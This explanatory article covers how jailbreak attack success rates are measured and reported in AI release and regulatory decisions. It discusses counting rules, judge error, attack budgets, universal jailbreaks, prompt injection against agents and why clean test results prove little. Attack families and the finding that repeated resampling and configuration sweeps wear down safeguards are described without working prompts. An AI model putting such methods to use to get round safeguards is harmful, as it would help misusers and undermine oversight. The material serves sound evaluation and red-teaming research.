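# How attack success rates shape AI release decisions and regulatory safety claims

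## What is an attack success rate, and how does it reach decision-makers?

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test for which a judge rules that an attack got past an AI system's safeguards. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, and usually add further barriers around the model. All such measures to hinder misuse are safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the system to give help that its safeguards should block, and the attack success rate is the usual measure of how well a jailbreak works. Academics report it in papers, and developers report it in the documents they publish with new models. Company executives, government testers and regulators see some version of it when they have to judge whether a model is safe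 enough to release.

### A test with 200 requests

Suppose a tester writes 200 requests that a chatbot should refuse. When the tester sends them unchanged, 6 get a harmful answer. The tester then rewrites all 200 with one known jailbreak, sends each once, and passes the answers to a judge, which may be a person, a written rule or another AI model. The judge marks 46 answers as successes for the attacker, so the attack success rate is 46/200, or 23%.

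The 6 harmful answers to the unaltered requests matter as well, because some of the 46 might have come without any jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) therefore read the attack success rate together with the rate for unaltered requests, and call the difference the Resilience Gap. In the example, the gap is 23% minus 3%, or 20 percentage points.

Any such test has six parts, and the tester has to settle every one of them before there is a number to report.

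| Part | What the tester settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Which harms to ask about, and in what words | 200 requests |
| Attack | How to get round the safeguards | One known jailbreak |
| Attack budget | The attempts, time, money and skill the attacker may use | One attempt per request |
| Target | Which model or product, with which settings | One chatbot |
| Judge | What counts as success, and who or what decides | One judge, answering yes or no |
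| Counting rule | How single verdicts become one percentage | Successes divided by requests |

The counting rule looks trivial as long as each request gets one attempt. With several attempts there is a choice to make. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version of the rule:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\,\right]$$

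Here $n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is one request, $y_{it}$ is the system's answer to it on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracket equals 1 if any of up to $K$ attempts succeeded. The result is a one-shot rate when $K=1$ and a best-of-$K$ rate when $K$ is larger. A best-of-$K$ rate is the fraction of requests, not of answers, that had at least one success.

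Suppose the tester in the example now makes five attempts at each request, and 230 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, spread across 94 different requests. The best-of-5 rate is 94/200, or 47%. Other researchers would average over all the attempts and report 230/1,000, or 23%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists both rules and a third, which counts a request as broken if any of several different attacks succeeds on it. All three are called "attack success rate", and choices other than the counting rule can also change the figure.

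Those 200 requests stand in for the requests that real misusers would send, much as the patients in a drug trial stand in for everyone with the disease. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this comparison to argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that a tester should be able to say what it estimates. That requires a threat model, which specifies who attacks, with what resources, for what purpose, and what counts as success. Their version includes an ideal standard of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a policy. The judge in the test only approximates that standard, often poorly.

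### Jailbreaks, injections and targets

An attack that works on 46 of 200 requests may be of little use to someone with a long project, who needs one good answer after another. Government testers therefore often look for universal jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose team searches for them, describes these as methods that get past the safeguards consistently enough to carry a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. Davies contrasts this with a one-off case in which a model says something toxic. Roughly, a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, though evaluators set the exact bar differently. The result of a search is often a yes or a no, or a number of hours, and may not include a percentage.

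Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, and the victim is usually the user. Many AI systems now work as agents that read web pages, emails and files and act on what they read. The attacker hides instructions in that material to turn the agent against the person it works for. Testers report success rates for these attacks too, but they have to define "success" differently. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for web agents, which separates cases where the attacker only diverted the agent from cases where the agent completed the attacker's goal. The same set of runs can therefore produce two success rates.

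Readers of an attack success rate also need to know what was attacked. A model-level test targets the model alone, with whatever refusal behavior it learned in training. A system-level test targets the deployed product with all its safeguards, which may include classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look harmful), account bans and access limits. OpenAI, for example, describes its approach as layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of misuse.

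Two products can even share one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 is open to the public with stricter safeguards in high-risk fields, and Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users with looser ones. An attack success rate for "the model" would be ambiguous between them, and each section of the card states which one Anthropic tested.

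A low rate is also easy to get, because a chatbot that refuses everything scores 0%. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". To judge whether safeguards are any good, a tester must also count false refusals, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

The measure predates chatbots. Maple and colleagues trace it to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early paper on adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these as inputs with small changes, chosen to be as damaging as possible, that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. The target was typically an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. An attacker would alter an image slightly and check whether the label changed.

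In that setting success is easy to recognize, since the label is either the one the attacker wanted or it isn't. Researchers also tended to report how much the attack had to change the input. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported a 97% "adversarial success rate", with an average of 4.02% of each input modified. The tables in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) give each attack's success rate and how much it had to distort the image.

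*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, warns that under some attack settings the success rate "cannot be used as a robustness measure". At one such setting, the success rate against one network was near zero, yet that network was among the most vulnerable when measured by how little distortion it took to fool it.

Jailbreak research adopted the percentage but mostly stopped reporting distortion, because there is no obvious way to measure how far a jailbroken request lies from the plain one. A page of text also has no correct label to check, so somebody has to judge whether the attack succeeded.

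Both changes are visible in AdvBench, the dataset that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built to test their own automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In one half of the dataset, the attacker must make the model output one of 500 harmful strings word for word, which a computer can check. The other half contains 500 harmful instructions, and the attack succeeds if the model "makes a reasonable attempt" at following them, which the researchers concede may take human judgment to decide. They made the attack success rate their primary metric. They said the dataset was meant to measure how well their attack got round existing guardrails, not to open a debate about what a model should be allowed to say.

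Other groups soon wrote their own attacks and, often, their own tests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attack was strongest. They created a common set of 510 harmful behaviors and used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. They hoped researchers would use it to improve attacks and defenses together. *JailbreakBench* (2024) followed with a public leaderboard, also for researchers working on attacks or defenses.

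Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a different complaint, which was about judges. Many earlier tests counted any answer that was not an outright refusal as a success, even when it was nonsense. StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts and a judge that scores how useful the answer is:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

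If the model refuses, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the answer is and one for how convincing it is, so a vague or incoherent answer also scores near 0. OpenAI has since used an adapted version of the test in its system cards.

Souly and colleagues deliberately chose StrongREJECT questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to grade, and publishing them creates no hazard. But it also means that the test does not measure uplift, the help an attacker gains beyond what existing tools give. Mazeika and colleagues included some behaviors for which a search engine would not be enough, though they did not require this of every item.

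None of this is a defect in a research benchmark for ranking attacks, which mainly has to compare them fairly. A decision to release a product depends on whether the test covers the harms the product could do, and on what it leaves out. Maple and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They say a benchmark meant for procurement, release decisions or regulatory reporting must come with stated reasons for including or excluding each attack and hazard, and an account of what remains uncovered.

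### From a paper to a legal claim

Attack success rates come from red teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally produced descriptions of what had gone wrong, and that people increasingly use it to produce rates and compare systems by them. These rates can then be reported to people who never saw the tests.

Other researchers are the first to read a paper's attack success rate, and they use it to decide which attack to test with next or which defense to build on. Safety staff at AI companies read the same papers to decide which attacks their own tests should include. If the rate makes an attack or defense look better than it is, somebody at this stage wastes a few months of work.

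Developers then report the attack success rate in a system card, also called a model card, which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that such cards are meant to provide essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. The company hopes the card will help developers who build on the model. These developers, known as deployers, must decide whether to use the model, for which tasks, and with what protection of their own. In 2026, VentureBeat read Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 with such decisions in mind. That card breaks down prompt injection rates by the agent's environment, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, and a corporate security team could use the breakdown to decide where to deploy the agent.

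A company may also have promised to publish a card. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, critics said it had broken commitments made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025).

Inside the company, the attack success rate goes to whoever approves the launch. That person judges it against the developer's frontier safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards a model needs before release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the usual components. The developer identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protection, tests whether the model has reached them, and prepares mitigations in case it has. A jailbreak test provides evidence about the mitigations. The executive must decide whether the safeguards are strong enough for the model's capabilities, and the developer may set out the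 reasons in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The system card comes later and mostly describes a decision the company has already made.

Government evaluators may test safeguards before or after launch. The UK institute (UK AISI) has red-teamed biosecurity safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers use the results to decide what to fix and whether to hold the release. Officials use them to judge whether companies' own assurances are enough or the state should ask for more. Officials do not always get the detail a buyer would want. When UK AISI published early jailbreak results in 2024, it scored the answers for compliance, correctness and completion but kept the models anonymous, Cybersecurity Dive reported, so the results gave evidence about the industry but could not help anyone choose between products.

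The route ends with claims to regulators and the public. Anthropic says in its card that a separate compliance framework documents how it meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. A regulator who reads such material must decide whether the developer has done what the law, or its own published framework, requires. The public gets a much shorter account. In its summary of safety tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor and refers readers to the full system card. Elsewhere it gives one percentage for how often Astra refused requests in "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", alongside the previous model's figure. That sentence doesn't describe the attacks, the budget or the judge, all of which a customer would need to know to tell whether the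 difference matters.

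## How does the way an attack success rate is measured change the number?

OpenAI gave its jailbreak percentage for GPT-6 Astra in a sentence that didn't specify the attacks, the budget or the judge. In several tests published in 2026, such choices changed the attack success rate by 50 percentage points or more while the model and the requests stayed the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, describe an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability, as defined by the threat model, that an attacker reaches a harmful goal drawn from a stated range of goals. Calling a system with a rate of 40% safer than one with a rate of 65% is therefore a claim about two such probabilities, and the measured percentages are only evidence for it.

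They name two conditions that together make such a comparison sound. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two probabilities be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate be a good measurement of its own probability, which takes requests that represent the attacker's goals and a judge whose verdicts match the real standard of success. Confidence intervals can't make up for failing either condition, because they only account for chance variation in the sample. A precise definition isn't enough either. A tester could count every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful and apply that rule perfectly, but the rate would be useless as a measure of safety.

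The argument applies only to rates that people want to compare. A red team doesn't need a rate to show that a vulnerability exists, because one working jailbreak is enough.

### One attempt or 392

The paper's main example of incoherence is a comparison that Huang, Gupta and colleagues published in 2023. Their new attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a model whose weights anyone can download, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for an earlier automated attack by Zou and colleagues.

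According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang's team tested the new attack by collecting 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge evaluated only that one. For the old attack, the team refined the wording of each request over 500 steps and then collected a single answer. The new attack's 0.89 is therefore in effect a best-of-392 rate, while the old attack's 0.31 is a one-shot rate. The new attack may still be better, but comparing these two figures can't establish that.

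The effect of repetition is easy to derive. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$ this is about 98%. An attack that works once in a hundred tries looks almost unstoppable at that budget.

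To find out how much of the 0.89 came from repetition, Chouldechova's team reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, taking 49 answers at every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 across almost all settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to something small. The average hardly moved, but 49 tries were enough to turn many of the small chances into successes.

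Chouldechova's team found a similar problem in a comparison by Chu and colleagues of 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Each jailbreak got about 50 tries per request, while the baseline, the plain request with no jailbreak, got one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's success rate was 0.31. When Chouldechova's team gave the plain requests 50 tries as well, at a high temperature, the rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6. The judges were not identical, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is weak evidence that even the best jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request.

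The best-of-$K$ rate can't be calculated from the one-shot rate alone, because requests differ in how easily they succeed. Suppose two systems each have a one-shot rate of 10%. In system A, every request has a 10% chance of succeeding on every attempt. In system B, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. System A's rate rises to 41% after 5 tries per request, 65% after 10, and 99.5% ($1-0.9^{50}$) after 50. System B's rate is 10% for any number of tries.

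For a whole test, the expected best-of-$K$ rate is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^K$ over all requests, where $p_i$ is the chance that a single attempt at request $i$ succeeds. A and B are the extremes for a one-shot rate of 10%, so any other system with that rate has a best-of-50 rate between 10% and 99.5%, if attempts are independent. The developer of B has to fix how the system responds to a particular set of requests, whereas the developer of A needs a way to stop people from trying 50 times, such as account bans.

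Real systems lie in between, and Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured where. They ran three attacks against two models on 159 requests from HarmBench, with two judges, and described the spread of the chances $p_i$ by a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries $N$ this gives

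$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the fitted curve, and a larger $\alpha$ means that the rate closes in on 100% faster. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success share as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^N$, was off by 12 points on average and tended to give estimates that were too low. A request with a 0.2% chance of success per try will usually show no successes in 100 tries, so the method predicts it will never succeed, but it has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

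The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the letters of a request had a lower success rate than a trained attack model at one try, but a higher one at 15 tries.

The formula's use of a beta distribution matters when judging safeguards, because it assumes that every request can eventually succeed. The predicted rate approaches 100% for every system as $N$ grows, so such a fit could not produce System B. The formula also assumes that nobody blocks the attacker's account during the attempts.

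### When the judge is wrong

Everything so far supposes that the judge is right. To see what happens when it isn't, let $a$ be the share of answers that really are successes by the standard in the threat model. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the probability that the judge marks a real success as a success. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the probability that it marks a failure as a success. Out of all answers, a share $a$ are real successes, and the judge marks $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a$ of the total correctly. The remaining $1-a$ are failures, and the judge wrongly adds $\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$. The one-shot rate that the tester should expect is the sum:

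$$\text{expected rate}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally unsafe systems, both with $a=0.5$. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it makes different mistakes. Its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16 on the first system, so the expected rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. Its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30 on the second, so the expected rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. A buyer would see a 14-point difference in safety that doesn't exist. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

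If the tester knows both error rates for the system in question, the formula can be turned round:

$$a=\frac{\text{rate}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This recovers 0.5 for both systems. Testers rarely can do this, since papers seldom report how the judge performs on each model separately.

False positives distort the measured attack success rate most when the true rate is low, as a developer hopes it will be at release. Suppose 1% of answers are real successes, and the judge correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. The expected measured rate is 5.9%, most of which comes from false positives. If the developer halves the number of real successes, the expected measured rate only falls to 5.4%.

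The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova's team cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a judge based on ChatGPT.

The largest swings are in the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted any answer as a success unless it contained a listed refusal phrase. A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers gave each answer a risk score. The model Qwen3-30B graded answers using the StrongREJECT instructions. In a separate test, they sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without any jailbreak, at the default temperature of Ollama,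 a common program for running open models.

| Test | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional-story attack, three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Plain requests to Llama 2, one try | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain requests to Llama 2, 100 tries | 100% | 80% | 50% |

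The translation attack puts the request into a language that the model has seen little of. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and last under Qwen3. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, but they didn't help with the request either. The judges differ in more than strictness, since the story attack's success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under Qwen3.

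In the last row, some of the "successes" under the keyword rule were incoherent text containing a few relevant words. The researchers read the answers and informally estimated the true figure at roughly 42%. Nobody had checked Qwen3 against independent human labels in this role. Even so, a model that refused all 50 requests when asked once seems to have given a harmful answer to around 20 of them when asked 100 times.

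Repeated attempts also increase the effect of judge error. A best-of-$K$ rate counts a request as broken if the judge flags any of the $K$ answers as harmful, so every extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive. Nguyen's team describe a hypothetical case in which the model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. With 50 attempts per request and independent errors, the expected attack success rate is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%.

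*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models and kept the answers that an automated StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 of these answers and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful, even though they counted an answer as harmful if the model was willing to help but got its facts wrong. The researchers also tested four other widely used judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. These judges did little better than chance, and could be wrong even when they agreed with one another.

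The judges look worse on this sample than they would on ordinary traffic, because it contains only answers that had already got past one automated judge and leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. But a best-of-$K$ rate depends on these doubtful positives. The researchers propose multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. In one comparison, an attack based on random variation and heavy resampling went from the highest rate to the lowest after this correction. The correction removes false successes but doesn't add back real ones that the judge missed, so the corrected rate can be too low. The researchers also suggest requiring several positive verdicts on a request before counting the attack on it as successful, which takes fewer resources.

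### Requests that break no policy

Even if a judge detects compliance perfectly, the success rate is misleading when complying does no harm. For their comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, up to 94% of the requests succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and attributed these high rates to harmless requests rather than to very unsafe models. For example, one request in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

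Chu's team reported that jailbreaks in the political activities category reached their highest success rate, over 0.80, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova's team call that conclusion misleading. They checked the category's ten requests against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the requests asked whether the model *can* do something forbidden, such as writing campaign material for particular groups of voters, and a model may answer yes without writing any.

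The 0.83 success rate for repeated plain requests comes from the same 160 requests. It is good evidence of how 50 tries affect a success rate, but not of how dangerous Llama 2 is.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related problem. A developer may report that a model resists fraud better than hate speech, but nobody calibrates requests for difficulty across categories, so the fraud requests may just have been easier to refuse. The comparison would make sense if testers drew the requests in each category from what users really send, because the difference would then reflect how often the model misbehaves in use.

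### The best version of an attack, or all of them

An attack usually has settings, such as which template to use or how many rounds of conversation to allow, and papers tend to report the configuration that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested what this leaves out by running two published attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. The first attack, run in nine configurations, has a second AI model rewrite the request over several rounds. The second, run in 36 configurations, puts the request into a code. For each attack, they compared the success rate of the best single configuration with what they call union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

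| Attack and target model | Average configuration | Best configuration | Union coverage | Gap between best and union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

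They want papers to publish union coverage along with a second figure, the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{average rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

This measure is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of them works. For the code attack on Mistral-7B it is 0.80, because the best configuration succeeds five times as often as the average one. Maple and colleagues accept that the best configuration's rate counts, since attackers will use that configuration. But they argue that the others matter too, because different configurations break different requests, and a defender who patches against only the best one leaves the system open to the rest.

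The gap of 18 to 33 points probably overstates this effect. Trying 36 configurations gives an attacker 36 attempts, and some of the extra successes would also have come from running the best configuration 36 times. The researchers don't report that comparison. They also used the HarmBench classifier as judge, one of the four that did so badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and it could produce a false positive on any of the 36 attempts per request. By the standard of conceptual coherence, 81% and 100% measure different things, and a reader needs to know how many attempts the 100% figure allowed.

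### Counting calls or counting compute

The natural remedy is to give every attack the same budget, but researchers disagree about what to count. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target, meaning the answers the attacker gets from the model under attack. It reruns 11 attacks on the 200 standard HarmBench requests, with up to 100 calls per request, and plots the success rate at every budget up to that limit.

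The ranking of attacks depended on how many attempts each was allowed. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that uses another AI model to search for a good wording had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for random variation. After 100 calls, random variation led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Nguyen's team found a larger reversal when they changed the allowance of two attacks to at most five answers each. Before the change, a rewriting attack led a story-based one by 64% to 32%. Afterwards it trailed by 16% to 66%, although the change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could start.

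He and colleagues give three reasons for counting calls to the target model: every attack on a closed model has to make them, providers limit them and watch for suspicious ones, and anyone can count them from outside. The researchers separately record calls to the attacker's own helper model, and none of the attacks driven by such a model makes few calls to both. The most successful one succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average and needed only about four calls to the target, but it called its helper model many times to prepare them.

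Even with equal calls, the comparison is not fair in every respect. The attack that takes the lead at 100 calls works by random variation and resampling. Attacks of this type had the largest drop in success rate when people checked the judge's verdicts. He's team used one automated judge, LlamaGuard 4, for all 11 attacks, so part of the lead may come from accumulated false positives.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. They use these rather than calls because one call can take far more computation than another. The approach borrows from classical computer security the idea of a work factor, the effort a break-in takes. They add up the operations used by the attacking model, the target and the judge, plot the success rate against this total, and find the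 amount of computation at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. They did this for ten open-weight models and three attacks, with at most ten attempts per request.

Measuring the computation an attack needs can reveal differences that success rates alone don't show. In one model family, a attack that used ready-made templates and little computation succeeded on 99% of requests for a model with half a billion parameters and 94% for one with 7 billion. The computation needed to reach a 50% success rate was less than three times as high for the larger model. For an attack that uses a lot of computation to optimize the wording, it was twenty times as high. Within a single model, some kinds of harm took about five times as much computation to elicit as others.

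The researchers also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. After ten attempts with the templates, the attack success rates were similar, at 86% for the original and 83% for the safety-trained version. Under the optimizing attack, the safety-trained version did worse, at 67% compared with 36% for the original. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have been misled about how the two models compare under the other.

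Part of the twentyfold rise, however, comes from measuring effort in computation. Running a model takes computation roughly in proportion to its size, so each attempt by the optimizing attack takes about 14 times as much on the larger model, even if that model is no harder to jailbreak. When an outsider attacks a company's chatbot, the company supplies the computation and the outsider can only guess at the amount, which is the main objection He's team raises against this unit.

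The disagreement looks smaller once the threat model is specified. Someone attacking a commercial product risks a ban with every suspicious call and may have plenty of computing power at home, so calls are the scarce resource. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has no account to lose, so computation is the better measure. An attacker can also substitute one for the other. Ehghaghi's team optimized attacks on a small open model and used them on a larger one that stood in for a closed system. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests and never came near half, but the computation-heavy part of the work needed no calls to the target. Neither unit captures skill, since the weeks an expert spends writing a template add nothing to either count. Everything could also be converted to money, and Ehghaghi and colleagues note that computation translates into dollars once the hardware or contract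 is known.

The proposals also differ in how much they condense the results. *Risk Under Pressure* reduces each curve to two summary numbers, and the Variant Sensitivity Measure is a single score. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to keep compliance, severity, resources and sensitivity to settings separate, because a combined score hides which of them changed. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, go further and drop the yes-or-no verdict. They fix different possible openings of an answer, sample many continuations of each, and estimate how risky each opening is. This revealed dangerous continuations even where the original answer looked safe, but it requires control over how the model begins its answer, which outside testers of a closed product often lack.

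A published percentage isn't enough to calculate any of these measures. Union coverage requires a record of which requests each configuration succeeded on, a budget curve requires the verdict on every attempt, and a correction for judge error requires the model's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues had to rerun the experiments from earlier jailbreak studies because the saved data were not detailed enough to reanalyze. A regulator who receives the percentage a year after the test may be unable to rerun it, because the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model.

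## What does it show when testers find no jailbreak?

Some safety claims contain no percentage. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1, and its card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, has nearly the same sentence. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic cited a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. SC Media reported that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. The strength of such a claim depends on how likely the testers were to find a jailbreak if one existed.

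### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, so many failures in a row would be very unlikely, so the tester can rule out large values. The usual convention is to rule out every $p$ that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of

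$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If all $n$ attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With 300 failed attempts, that limit is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug companies have to use the same rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that none of $n$ patients had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

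If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who also gets 300 tries would succeed with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. This follows from how the 1% figure was calculated, as the rate at which 300 tries all fail only 5% of the time. A test that finds no jailbreak therefore can't rule out that an attacker with as many tries as the tester is almost certain to succeed. To show that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance, the tester would need about 17,500 failures in a row.

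Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests once, and it refused them all. By the same rule, the success rate could still be as high as 6%, so the harmful answers that appeared when they repeated the requests don't contradict the refusals.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many requests must produce no harmful answers to rule out a given attack success rate. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 requests, 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers in a test of 520 requests, the size of AdvBench.

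Kaur still thinks clean results have some value. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run on 520 requests divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower one. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same run divides the odds by only 1.3. Clean benchmarks can therefore support claims about common failures but provide very little evidence about rare ones. Nobody has good measurements of how rare failures are on requests about weapons of mass destruction, where a single failure could matter most.

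### Why the rule is too kind

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But attackers keep whatever nearly worked and change the rest, so their hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than their first. The 1% limit applies only to attempts like the ones the tester made. Kaur points out that finding no jailbreak with one mix of requests puts no upper limit on the success rate for a different mix, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

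The problem is worst when the test is a fixed set of known attacks. In adaptive testing, by contrast, the attacker sees how the safeguards respond and revises the attack. Researchers commonly test new defenses on fixed sets, but defenses with near-zero attack success rates on those sets have often failed under adaptive testing, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defenses for a small open model. Averaged across the defenses, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defenses that did best against fixed ones. However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so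 some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

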